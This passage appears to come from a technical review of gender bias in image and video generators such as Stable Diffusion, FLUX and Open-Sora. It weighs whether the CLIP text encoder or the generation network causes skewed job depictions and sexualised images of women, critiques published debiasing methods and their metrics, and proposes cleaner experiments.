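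The training target is a midpoint in CLIP's own embedding space, not a count of the men and women in the generated images. A large effect on the images would therefore suggest that the encoder's bias had influenced them.

Changing the text encoder had a large effect. On a bias score where 0 means balance, Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.33. If the score is the difference between the shares of men and women, as in similar studies, the more common gender's average share of images in version 1.5 fell from about 87% to 65%.

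This result doesn't establish that the encoder causes 59% of the bias. The midpoint depends on CLIP's image encoder, which has its own biases, and the noise prediction network uses the hidden states of every token rather than the single embedding that the loss moves to the midpoint. The researchers also compared settings by how balanced the pictures were, so the result partly reflects compensation. Used alone, the main loss term, which equalizes the distances, brought only a limited improvement. The paper attributes this to overfitting.

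The correction was also weaker for other prompts. For 30 less formulaic prompts about jobs, Stable Diffusion 1.5's score improved only from 0.61 to 0.48. In version 2.1, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 for pictures of two people and from 0.70 to 0.62 for pictures of three. If the fine-tuning had removed the job word's own gender association, the improvement should have carried over better to new wording.

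The paper includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the distances are equal exactly when the images show equal numbers of men and women. Since a bias of 0.30 remains, either the fine-tuning did not make the distances equal for the test prompts or the assumptions do not hold for Stable Diffusion. The assumptions would fail, for example, if the noise prediction network had a male or female default.

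To protect image quality, the researchers kept the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising and then switched to the new one. When they switched much later, the bias was about as strong as with no correction, because the features that show gender had already formed.

### A correction for generated video

In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) tried a different correction on Open-Sora, an open model that generates short videos from prompts using both CLIP and T5 as text encoders. They argue that the bias in such videos comes mainly from the text encoder.

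They scored the lean of 16 job titles in CLIP. For each job they embedded neutral, male and female versions of the same sentences, such as "A nurse is writing a report". They combined the differences between the male and female versions into one gender axis $g$, giving more weight to jobs with a stronger lean. A job's gender-leaning score is the inner product of its neutral embedding $v$ with this axis:

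$$s_{\text{job}}=\langle v,g\rangle$$

They say the score correlates with gender in the videos, but they compared the two for only four jobs, with 100 videos each, and give no correlation coefficient. "CEO" and "doctor" leaned male in CLIP and gave mostly men, while "nurse" and "teacher" leaned female and gave mostly women. These four stereotypes are well known, so the scores and videos would probably match even if CLIP and the video network had each learned them separately. The result for "teacher" also depends on the measure, since Kuchlous and colleagues found the word slightly closer to "male".

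To correct a prompt, Zhong and colleagues replace its CLIP embedding with a blend of the two gendered versions. Let $v_{\text{maj}}$ be the version with the gender that dominates the job and $v_{\text{min}}$ the version with the other, both scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The new embedding lies on the arc that joins them:

$$v_{\text{fair}}=\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_{\text{maj}}+\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_{\text{min}}$$

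If the neutral prompt is closer to the majority version, then

$$\lambda=\frac{\delta_{\text{maj}}}{\delta_{\text{maj}}+\delta_{\text{min}}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{maj}}$ and $\delta_{\text{min}}$ are the neutral prompt's angles to the two versions. In Kuchlous and colleagues' measurements, "nurse" was about 13 degrees from "female nurse" and 18 from "male nurse", which gives $\lambda=13/31$, or 0.42. The midpoint would be 0.5. At 0.42 the new embedding is closer to "male nurse", so the method doesn't simply remove the encoder's lean. It reverses it, and a reversed lean can offset a female default in the network as well as one in the encoder.

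Zhong and colleagues made 60 videos per job and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video, label the people's gender. They scored the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed shares $p$ and an even split $q$:

$$\text{VFR}=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 0 for an even split and about 0.216 if everyone has the same gender. It is hard to interpret directly, so the table also converts it into the share of the more common gender.

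| Job | Score before | Score after | More common gender before | More common gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.135 | 0.028 | 94% | 73% |
| doctor | 0.107 | 0.021 | 91% | 70% |
| nurse | 0.172 | 0.015 | 98% | 67% |
| teacher | 0.007 | 0.021 | 62% | 70% |

Three of the four jobs became much more balanced. "Teacher" started out nearly balanced and became less so, though the difference of about five videos could easily be chance. Human labels showed a slight improvement for "teacher". The score doesn't show which gender is in the majority, so the 67% for nurses after the correction could be women or men.

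The T5 vectors stayed the same in this test, so CLIP's vectors clearly influence gender in Open-Sora, although CLIP is only one of its two encoders. Applying the method to T5 instead gave an average score of 0.122 for CEOs and doctors, almost exactly what Open-Sora scores with no correction. Zhong and colleagues call this severe over-debiasing, which would mean that most of the CEOs and doctors had become women. A correction that did nothing would give nearly the same score. But correcting both encoders also gave 0.122, compared with 0.025 for CLIP alone, so changing T5's vectors evidently did have an effect.

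### Subtracting a gender direction for each job

Wu and colleagues' method for Stable Diffusion, SAE Debias, changes less of the prompt. It uses the gender directions that they derived from biographies in 28 professions. With $\mu$ as the average of the sparse autoencoder's components for one gender, the direction for profession $P$ is

$$\Delta h^{(P)}=\mu^{(P)}_{\text{male}}-\mu^{(P)}_{\text{female}}$$

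When a prompt names the profession, they change the hidden state $z$ of the job word to

$$z'=z+W_{\text{dec}}\big(\gamma\,\Delta h^{(P)}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}$ converts components back into a hidden state and $\gamma$ is a small negative number that sets the strength. For a job outside the 28, they use a weighted average of the stored directions, with more weight on those most similar to the new job word.

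Taken literally, this formula shifts every job towards women, because the difference always runs from women to men and $\gamma$ is always negative. That would reduce the imbalance among plumbers but worsen it among nurses. The published skew score doesn't record which gender is overrepresented, so this problem wouldn't show up in the score.

On neutral prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the skew (the average share of pictures showing a profession's more common gender) fell only from 85.18% to 83.49%, a drop of 14 pictures out of 830. An exact balance in every profession would give 50%, and choosing genders at random would give 62%. The method closed about 7% of the gap between the original skew and the random level. Chance alone could move the average by about one percentage point.

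SDXL improved more, by over six percentage points, but its Inception Score dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. This score is high when an image classifier identifies each picture with high confidence and the set of pictures is varied. Wu and colleagues write that their method preserves quality, which fits the nearly unchanged scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not SDXL's drop. A lower score can mean less clear pictures or less variety, and either could affect the gender count for reasons unrelated to the encoder's bias. Wu and colleagues also changed only the larger of SDXL's two text encoders.

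One reason for the weak effect may be that the method edits only the job word, although the tokens after it can carry the same gender association.

Li, Chang and Chen, in *How Bias Binds*, show this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", which tends to produce women. They removed the part of a token's vector $c$ that points in the direction $u$ of the word "woman":

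$$c^*=c-\frac{\langle c,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u$$

When Li and colleagues removed the meaning of "woman" from the token for "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone, the pictures barely changed. When they removed it from both tokens of "an assistant" or all three of "a pink hat", the assistant began to look male. When they removed it from all five, the generator drew a hat and no person. They suggest that a noun's meaning spreads to neighbouring tokens, and that "woman" and "person" share so much meaning that removing too much of one removes the other.

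These are only example pictures, but they show how a method can fail for reasons unrelated to the source of the bias. Editing one token may leave most of the encoder's gender information in place, and a broader edit may destroy the subject of the picture.

### Projection, pruning and interpolation

Wu and colleagues compared SAE Debias with three other ways of changing CLIP's vectors. Calibrated projection, a method by Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues, removes gender directions from the text embedding, much like the formula above. The calibration brings the embeddings of pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" close together. CLIP-clip prunes the coordinates that carry the most information about gender. SFID keeps those coordinates but replaces their values with values from examples whose gender a classifier predicts with low confidence.

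The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns show how often the generator drew the wrong gender when the prompt specified one.

| Method | Skew, neutral prompts | Errors, "a man" | Errors, "a woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.18% | 1.45% | 0.24% |
| SFID | 84.58% | 1.20% | 0.12% |
| CLIP-clip | 84.70% | 1.08% | 0.00% |
| SAE Debias | 83.49% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| calibrated projection | 99.76% | 0.24% | 99.64% |

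SFID and CLIP-clip changed the balance by four or five pictures out of 830, which is well within chance. They also left the generator's response to "a man" and "a woman" intact, so the noise prediction network could still detect gender from the text. Their failure to balance the neutral prompts is therefore weak evidence about where the bias comes from.

Calibrated projection had a far stronger effect, but in the wrong direction. Almost every "woman" prompt produced a picture of a man, and the neutral prompts produced pictures of almost only one gender, presumably also men. The projection may have made the male, female and neutral prompts nearly identical to the network, which then defaulted to men. That would be evidence of bias downstream of the encoder, since removing gender from the text would have made the pictures more skewed. But the projection may instead have moved the vectors into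 a region that the network renders as male, in which case the result would not be evidence of a male default.

Another team, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), found a similar result in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. The same method raised the gender bias of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.67 to 0.98, on a score where 1 means that the images for each job show only one gender.

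Calibrated projection does much better in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. *LightFair* reports that the projection lowered the bias score there from 0.85 to 0.43. In Wu and colleagues' test, it reduced the skew to 76.57%, the lowest of the four methods, although they write that SAE Debias had the best skew on every model. With the projection, the generator still drew the wrong gender for 15% of "woman" prompts and 9% of "man" prompts. Researchers who tested only one of these generators could have concluded that changing the text vectors worsens gender bias or that it removes much of the bias, depending on which generator they used.

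### Correcting the noise prediction network instead

Shen and colleagues used one training method on different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the results on the same 50 occupations. This comes close to testing whether a successful correction at one point in the generator shows that the bias began there. If it does, correcting the noise prediction network should work poorly whenever correcting the text encoder works well.

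The researchers generated a batch of pictures, used a classifier to estimate the gender of each face, and assigned each picture a target gender that would balance the batch with the fewest changes. They then adjusted the chosen part of the generator to bring the pictures closer to their targets. This is the purest example of compensation, because the training directly optimizes the gender balance of the pictures.

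| Part they trained | Gender bias |
|---|---|
| none | 0.67 |
| five extra tokens before the prompt | 0.24 |
| text encoder | 0.23 |
| noise prediction network | 0.22 |
| text encoder and noise prediction network | 0.17 |

The score is the average difference between the shares of men and women for a job, so a score of 0.23 corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. With 60 pictures per job, choosing men or women at random would give a score of about 0.10.

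Intervening on the text encoder worked as well as intervening on the noise prediction network. A paper that reported only one of these results could therefore appear to show that the bias sits in that component.

When Shen and colleagues trained only the vectors of the five extra tokens, the pictures became almost as balanced, even though the text encoder and the noise prediction network kept all their original biases. The tokens acted like an added instruction to vary the gender.

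The corrections differed in their side effects. Training the noise prediction network kept the pictures closest to the originals but sometimes spoiled skin texture. The network also learned to produce faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and a person would assign to the other, so this method's score of 0.22 probably overstates the improvement. Shen and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the text encoder or the prompt for these reasons, which concern picture quality and not the origin of the bias.

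*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents DiffLens, a method that works inside the noise prediction network. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find the components of the network's hidden states that most affect gender in the generated image, then adjusts them.

*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* compares debiasing methods on four jobs, with 500 pictures each. The gender score, where 0 is balanced, was 0.564 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. It fell to 0.046 with DiffLens and to 0.050 with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned text encoder. It fell only to 0.412 with UCE, which edits the matrices that produce the keys and values for cross-attention. DiffLens and UCE both intervene in the noise prediction network, so interventions there can also be weak or strong.

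The same paper proposes a method that changes both the text encoder and the noise prediction network, and this method scored 0.032. In the paper's examples, realigning only the text encoder produced incoherent pictures, and also adjusting the noise prediction network made them coherent. A change in the share of women may therefore reflect damage to the prompt's encoding rather than the removal of a bias.

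### When text and image change each other

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the prompt's text vectors stay the same while the image forms. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 process text and image tokens together, and each layer of the network updates both, so the developing image can alter the text vectors.

In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the generator's layers that affect the gender shown in an image. They ran the generator on two prompts that differed only in gender or race, starting from the same noise. They then copied the image tokens' output at one layer from the first run into the second and checked how far the second image moved towards the first. A few layers, such as 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, had much more influence than the rest.

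For each of these layers, they trained a vector that shifts the image tokens towards a chosen gender and added it only during the early steps. They did not change the text tokens directly. The table compares the result with two methods that alter the text embeddings. FairImagen projects them towards a neutral representation, and Weak Guidance adds an explicit gender signal. The figures are average shares of the more common gender, converted from the published fairness scores on the assumption that the researchers scored each job separately.

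| Method | Where it acts | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 96% | 94% |
| FairImagen | text | 88% | 91% |
| Weak Guidance | text | 76% | 85% |
| FairFlow | image tokens | 70% | 70% |

With only six pictures per job, random choices would average about 66%, so FairFlow scored close to the best one could expect from chance.

Of the two text methods, compensating by adding a gender signal worked better than neutralising by removing one, as it would if much of the imbalance came from the network. Zhong and colleagues also found that FairImagen did little in Open-Sora, where the score for nurses fell from 0.172 to 0.154 and the score for CEOs rose slightly. This is some of the better evidence that the network contributes a lot to the imbalance, but FairImagen may also leave gender information in the text, as SFID and CLIP-clip apparently do.

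FairFlow's success can't settle the question either, because it also compensates for the bias by using vectors to add a gender that the neutral prompt did not specify. The choice of layers also mattered less than the paper suggests. In Stable Diffusion 3, the same kind of intervention raised the gender fairness score from 0.113 to 0.430 at random layers, compared with 0.597 at the selected ones.

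Chen and colleagues then tracked the text vectors through Stable Diffusion 3. Early in generation, the vectors of a neutral job prompt moved closer to those of the stereotyped version, such as "female nurse", than to those of the version naming the other gender. When the researchers steered only the image tokens, the text vectors moved back away from the stereotyped version.

The steering result is good evidence that the developing picture can add gender to the text vectors. The drift without steering is harder to interpret, because the encoder's vector for "nurse" may already have leaned female and caused the drift. In such generators, a gender lean in the text vectors partway through the network may have come from the picture, so only a lean in the vectors that enter the network can count as encoder bias.

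### An experiment that could separate the two sources

In a better test with Stable Diffusion 1, the researchers would choose the change to the text vectors before looking at any pictures, so they couldn't tune it until it compensated for the network.

Researchers would first need to decide what counts as neutral. Since the zero point of CLIP's gender lean is uncertain, they could give all jobs the same lean instead of trying to remove it. For 100 jobs, they would measure how far the hidden states of the job word and every token after it lean towards the female version of the prompt. They would then shift each job along its own gender direction until its lean matched the average. Ideally, they would measure the lean after the matrices that produce the keys and values.

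If "nurse" still gave 90% women and "firefighter" 5%, the network would be distinguishing the jobs without relying on the encoder's gender bias. If both gave about the same share of women, the encoder's bias would account for the original difference. If the gap narrowed but didn't close, the amount it narrowed would give an estimate of how much of the difference depends on the encoder.

Several checks would guard against a misleading result. Prompts for a "male nurse" or "female nurse" should still produce the requested gender, a check that calibrated projection failed in Stable Diffusion 1.4. People who don't know which version made a picture should still recognise the job. A shift of the same size in an unrelated direction should not change the gender balance. The researchers should also report the share of women, not only a score that doesn't show which way the imbalance runs. People or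 a classifier other than CLIP should do the count.

They could also shift "nurse" by several amounts in both directions. Suppose that moving it all the way to "male nurse" reduces the share of women from 90% to nearly zero, but removing the lean reduces it only to 88%. Changing the text vectors could then greatly change the images, but the encoder's bias would explain almost none of the imbalance. None of the studies above reports both numbers for the same job.

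This experiment would show how much a trained generator relies on the encoder's bias. But the network learned from prompts encoded with that bias, and it might have learned different associations from a neutral encoder. Testing that would require retraining the network.

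## Whether generated images of women show the same stress on appearance

Most debiasing methods are designed to change how many of the nurses or engineers in generated images are women. The claim about physical features concerns how a generator depicts a woman when the prompt specifies one, and fewer studies have examined that.

The finding about hair in the Congress portraits doesn't apply directly to generated pictures. Labels can mention a woman's hair and leave out a man's, but a picture of either has to show a head. If generated pictures stress women's appearance more, they must do so in other ways, such as more exposed skin, more make-up, or faces that resemble those generated for the word "attractive".

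### Clothing and emotion in CLIP

*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of how CLIP represents women's bodies. Psychologists use "sexual objectification" to mean treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts. People attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to someone they see this way. The researchers looked for the same pattern in eight of OpenAI's CLIP models and one OpenCLIP model.

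The researchers used a standard set of photographs of ten White women. Each woman appears from the waist up with several expressions, sometimes in a black shirt and sometimes in a black bra. For each photograph, the researchers calculated the average similarity to phrases such as "angry person" and subtracted the average similarity to the same phrases without the emotion word. The effect size $d$ compares the 20 photographs with a shirt to the 20 with a bra, in standard deviations, and is positive if the emotion phrases fit the photographs with a shirt better.

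The effect was significant in seven of the nine models for strong expressions of anger and in five for strong sadness. The results for happiness were inconsistent.

Another test used non-sexual photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 women and 20 men for each profession. It measured whether sexual descriptions (such as "person to kiss"), relative to words for the profession, fit the photographs of women better than those of men. This difference was statistically significant in eight models for business, seven for medicine and three for science.

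The table gives the results for three of the models. Brackets mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.09 | 0.95 | (0.22) | 0.60 | (0.37) | 1.03 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | (0.26) | (0.33) | −1.08 | (−0.07) | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

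The middle row matters most for image generation, because Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder of ViT-L/14. That model showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, and the effect for happiness was reversed: "happy" matched the women in bras better. The abstract's general statement that CLIP separates emotion from partially clothed women therefore doesn't hold for this model.

The emotion test also lacks two controls. It included no photographs of men because, as Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge, no comparable database of men exists. The results therefore can't show whether CLIP would also associate a shirtless man less with emotion. The test also didn't try adjectives unrelated to emotion. If CLIP matched "tall person" to the women in bras less well than "person", the effect would have little to do with emotion in particular.

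The test on professionals does compare women with men, but its score mixes two differences. Let $S$ be the average similarity to the sexual descriptions and $P$ the average similarity to the professional ones, with $w$ for women and $m$ for men. The numerator of the effect size is

$$(S_w-P_w)-(S_m-P_m)=(S_w-S_m)+(P_m-P_w)$$

The result can be positive because the sexual descriptions fit the women better, or because "doctor" fits the men better. Suppose the sexual descriptions have a similarity of 0.18 with both groups, while "doctor" has 0.22 with the women and 0.25 with the men. The positive result would then suggest that CLIP associates female doctors with sex, although it only associates male doctors more strongly with medicine. This problem is realistic, since Yasser and colleagues found that another ViT-L/14 model labelled most female doctors as nurses. Reporting the two differences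 separately would show which one produced the result.

### What the saliency maps and captions add

Wolfe and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a model's score. They gave CLIP prompts such as "a photo of a happy person" and averaged the maps. The averaged maps highlighted the face for women in shirts, and the face and chest for women in bras.

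These maps are the closest match in the literature on CLIP to the phrase "attention to physical features", because they concern regions of a picture instead of labels. But they compare women with other women, so they don't show that CLIP responds more to women's bodies than to men's. A bra against bare skin may also simply stand out more than a plain black shirt.

For the captioning test, the team used Antarctic Captions, a system in which CLIP selects candidate words for a picture, a language model turns them into sentences, and CLIP ranks the results. Across 1,000 captions per photograph, words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she wore a bra. This shows that CLIP's associations can affect another system's output, though here CLIP chooses both the words and the final captions. The captions are also short, so mentioning clothing may leave no room to mention a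 smile.

These tests all use CLIP's image encoder. The team also generated pictures with Stable Diffusion and with VQGAN guided by CLIP. An automatic detector flagged pictures of female subjects as sexualised far more often than those of male subjects.

In the VQGAN system, CLIP is again the only link between prompt and picture, so it very likely causes much of that gap. The result for Stable Diffusion is harder to explain. Its noise prediction network learned from LAION's web pictures, and an audit of the related LAION-400M collection found pornography in it. The network could have learned to sexualise women from those pictures whatever text encoder it used. Wolfe and colleagues didn't change the text encoder or measure its associations separately, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the result came from the text encoder or the training pictures.

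### Differences between nationalities

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, examined only pictures. They wrote 136 prompts for front-facing photos, varying the person's gender and the country or continent, and generated 50 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The researchers first used CLIP to compare the pictures with one another. Pictures of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to pictures of men, 0.59 to pictures of women and 0.41 to pictures of nonbinary people. They were also much more similar to pictures of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68) than to pictures of people from Africa or Asia (both just over 0.4). The researchers' own visual ratings largely matched the scores, but biases in CLIP's image encoder could still have distorted the comparison.

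Ghosh and Caliskan discovered the sexualisation by accident, when Stable Diffusion's safety filter began replacing pictures of women with black squares. They then ran a separate detector that scores how "sexy" a picture is. The average score was 0.26 for women, 0.10 for people of nonbinary gender and 0.04 for men. Scores varied widely by country.

| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
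| woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| woman from Peru | 0.63 |
| woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| woman from India | 0.39 |
| woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| woman from Australia | 0.23 |
| woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| woman from Japan | 0.13 |

This pattern is mostly about Latin America, although the paper describes it as the sexualisation of women of colour. Ethiopian and Japanese women scored slightly below British women, and Egyptian women, whom the paper lists among the sexualised groups, scored below American women. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the detector is supposed to give each picture probabilities for five categories totalling 1, yet the average "sexy" and "neutral" scores for Colombia alone add up to 1.24. The ranking is probably more reliable than the values, especially as the authors saw the same contrast by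 eye. Pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American women accentuated the breasts and hips.

Ghosh and Caliskan didn't test the text encoder. Changing "the UK" to "Venezuela" in a prompt can affect the images only through the text vectors, but those vectors need only identify the country. The noise prediction network could have learned the rest from pictures paired with the country's name in its training data. Ghosh and Caliskan see the result as at least partly a sign of bias in LAION.

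### Dresses, suits and ties

Clothing is easier to judge than sexualisation, and people can count it without guessing anyone's gender. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues combined "a woman" and "a man" with 16 situations in prompts, such as "riding a bike", and had people record which of 15 items of clothing appeared in the images. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 2 and CogView2, which composes a picture piece by piece and has no CLIP text encoder.

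With $f_{\text{woman},j}$ as the share of the pictures of women that contain item $j$, their summary score is

$$\text{GEP}=\frac1{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}|f_{\text{woman},j}-f_{\text{man},j}|$$

When the prompt didn't mention clothes, this average gap was 0.07 for Stable Diffusion, 0.05 for DALL-E 2 and 0.02 for CogView2. CogView2's low score is partly due to poor picture quality, which left fewer recognisable clothes to count. In a second set of prompts, the researchers asked for each item by name, as in "a man in a dress riding a bike". The table shows how many percentage points more often the item appeared on women. Negative numbers mean that it appeared more often on men.

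| Item | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2 | CogView2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dress, not requested | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| suit, not requested | −16 | −4 | 0 |
| tie, not requested | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| dress, requested | 64 | 88 | 64 |
| suit, requested | −16 | −1 | −30 |
| tie, requested | −35 | −6 | −19 |

Each share in the unprompted rows is based on only 80 pictures, so a gap of a few points may be chance. The gaps for the requested dress are much larger than that. Stable Diffusion drew it for 91% of women and 28% of men, and DALL-E 2 drew it for 99% of women and 11% of men.

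These results fit those of Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, who found bow ties and bikinis when they traced gendered prompts through Stable Diffusion. But they give little support to the idea that pictures of women stress appearance more. When the prompts didn't mention clothes, the average item on the list appeared in 12% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of men and only 7% of its pictures of women. The list may have missed items that women often wear, such as blouses, but on this evidence clothes differ by gender and are not more prominent in pictures of women. CogView2's large gap for dresses also shows that a generator can produce this difference without CLIP's text encoder.

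Another result from Zhang and colleagues bears on the Congress labels. They tried to replace the human counts with similarity scores from CLIP ViT-L/14 and found that the person's gender affected the scores even when the picture showed the clothing. Among pictures that showed jeans, CLIP's score for "jeans" was 0.013 higher for women than for men, about a third of the 0.040 difference between pictures with jeans and pictures without. Among pictures that showed skirts, men scored higher.

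This comparison is close to the test that the hair labels lacked, because both the women and the men have the feature. If CLIP generally gave more weight to women's appearance, women should score higher on both items. They scored higher on one and lower on the other, which suggests that the effect depends on the item, perhaps because a skirt on a man is unusual enough to stand out. However, the pictures were generated, and the women's jeans may have been more visible than the men's.

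### Attractive by default

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether generated images stress women's looks. The researchers generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using prompts that named a race and a gender. Some prompts also included a word such as "attractive", "unattractive", "intelligent" or "unhappy". The researchers cropped each picture to the face.

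For each race and gender, they checked whether the faces with trait $a$ were closer to the "attractive" or the "unattractive" faces of the same group:

$$L^{(a)}=\text{mean distance to unattractive}-\text{mean distance to attractive}$$

A positive score means the faces resemble the attractive ones more. Positive traits such as "intelligent" generally scored above zero and negative traits below it. The prompts with no trait are more relevant here. They produced faces that leaned towards "unattractive" in Stable Diffusion 2.1. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, by CLIP's measure, the women's faces were closer to "attractive" and the men's to "unattractive".

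CLIP is a questionable tool for measuring this. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* and found evidence of the biases people show when they judge character from faces. Doh and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with ArcFace, a face recognition network. On a related score based on correlations, neutral women in Stable Diffusion 3.5 leaned towards "attractive" by 0.049 to 0.073, depending on race, compared with −0.011 to 0.014 for men. So the gender gap is not just a product of CLIP's embeddings.

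The reported p-values, below $10^{-16}$, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers compared every neutral face with every attractive one, so 200 faces of each kind produced 40,000 pairs, which are far from independent. The same scores could also arise if the word "unattractive" changes women's faces more drastically than men's, because women's neutral faces would then be closer to the attractive end of the scale even if the generator had not beautified them.

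Doh and colleagues tested only pictures, and their comparison of versions does not fit well with CLIP being the cause. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses only a CLIP text encoder, while 3.5 combines CLIP with T5, yet 3.5 showed women as attractive by default. The two versions differ in many other ways, including the use of machine-written captions and of aesthetic rankings to choose training pictures. Such rankings could favour polished pictures of women whatever the encoder.

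The study also found that gender classifiers do worse on women who don't look stereotypically feminine. On Stable Diffusion 2.1's faces, DeepFace's label matched the prompted gender for 68.7% of "happy" women and 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. For neutral prompts, it matched for 51.1% of women and 99.6% of men. At those rates, a set of pictures with equal numbers of women and men would appear to be only 26% women, so a classifier's bias about appearance can look like a shortage of women in the pictures. FairFace, the classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used for Fair Diffusion, did much better, matching the prompt for 96.8% of neutral women.

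Doh and colleagues found more exposed skin in pictures of women from both versions. A detector also flagged women's pictures as sexual more often, though the researchers note that such detectors tend to flag women too readily.

For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite and had women and non-binary people rate 1,200 of them. Raters found the pictures of non-binary people younger and more sexualised. Prompts with supposedly ugly traits, such as "a wide nose", produced more sexual pictures whatever the gender. All of these prompts described someone's appearance, so the results show little about what a generator adds on its own, but they are evidence against the idea that it sexualises only women.

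### Sexualisation added by a scoring model

Developers often use a reward model, a network that scores how good a picture is, to improve a generator's output. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Bias at the End of the Score* that this step can sexualise women. They left the prompt, the text encoder and the noise prediction network unchanged, and adjusted only the random noise from which the picture starts to raise the score.

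PickScore is a reward model built from CLIP and trained on people's choices between pictures. With PickScore, the share of pictures a detector flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PixArt-α, which processes prompts with T5 instead of CLIP, had the largest increase in flagged pictures, 25%.

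This is good causal evidence about how women look in generated pictures, because only the score guides the change. It doesn't show that the bias started in CLIP, because PickScore also learned from human preferences, and people who prefer sexualised pictures of women could have taught it the same bias. Comparing PickScore with the original CLIP model, before that training, could separate the two explanations.

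### The missing test of the word "woman"

The hair labels depended on CLIP's image encoder as well as its text encoder, and a bias in one may not be equally strong in the other. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) ran the same kinds of association test on each encoder separately and got different results. The image encoder linked men with careers. On the gender and science test, the text encoder had a large, significant bias, while the image encoder's score was smaller, not significant and in the opposite direction.

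CLIP's text encoder may associate women with appearance, since it learned from internet captions. Earlier work on word embeddings, cited by Wolfe and colleagues, found that internet language associates women with appearance and sexual content, and men with engineering and sports. To connect this to generated pictures, researchers would have to measure an association between "woman" and appearance words in CLIP's text vectors and show that removing it changes the pictures. No published study seems to have done both. Kuchlous and colleagues measured gender in those vectors for jobs, not appearance, and methods that alter the vectors have mostly aimed to balance the number of women and men.

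*Reflecting the Male Gaze* (2024), a study of novels, offers a model for the first step. It compares how closely male and female words are associated with a dictionary's list of appearance words in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. For CLIP, let $e$ be the text encoder, $A$ a list of appearance words and $B$ a list of control words, such as adjectives about character. The appearance link for "woman" is then

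$$\Delta=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\,g(a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\,g(b)$$

$$g(x)=\cos(e(\text{woman}),e(x))-\cos(e(\text{man}),e(x))$$

The control words matter because "woman" might be closer than "man" to adjectives in general. If "woman" were 0.020 closer than "man" to appearance words and 0.015 closer to the control words, only 0.005 of the difference would be specific to appearance. As with the Congress labels, a fair list of appearance words needs as many for men's looks as for women's. The test should use the hidden states as well as CLIP's final text vectors.

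The second step is harder. Researchers would reduce the appearance part of the vectors for "woman" until it matched that for "man", then generate pictures from the same starting noise as before. But pictures show that someone is a woman partly through long hair and dresses, so removing too much could produce a picture of a man or spoil the picture, as happened when Li and colleagues removed the meaning of "woman" from a whole prompt. One group of people would have to confirm that the new pictures still show women. A second group, not told which version they were seeing, could rate make-up, exposed skin and how much of the frame the body fills.

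The pictures of men would need the same ratings, because the question is whether the images stress women's appearance more than men's. If women became less polished and less exposed relative to men, and the change passed those checks, the text encoder's link between women and appearance would be a cause. If the link was gone from every token and the pictures stayed the same, the noise prediction network must have learned to draw women that way from its own training pictures.
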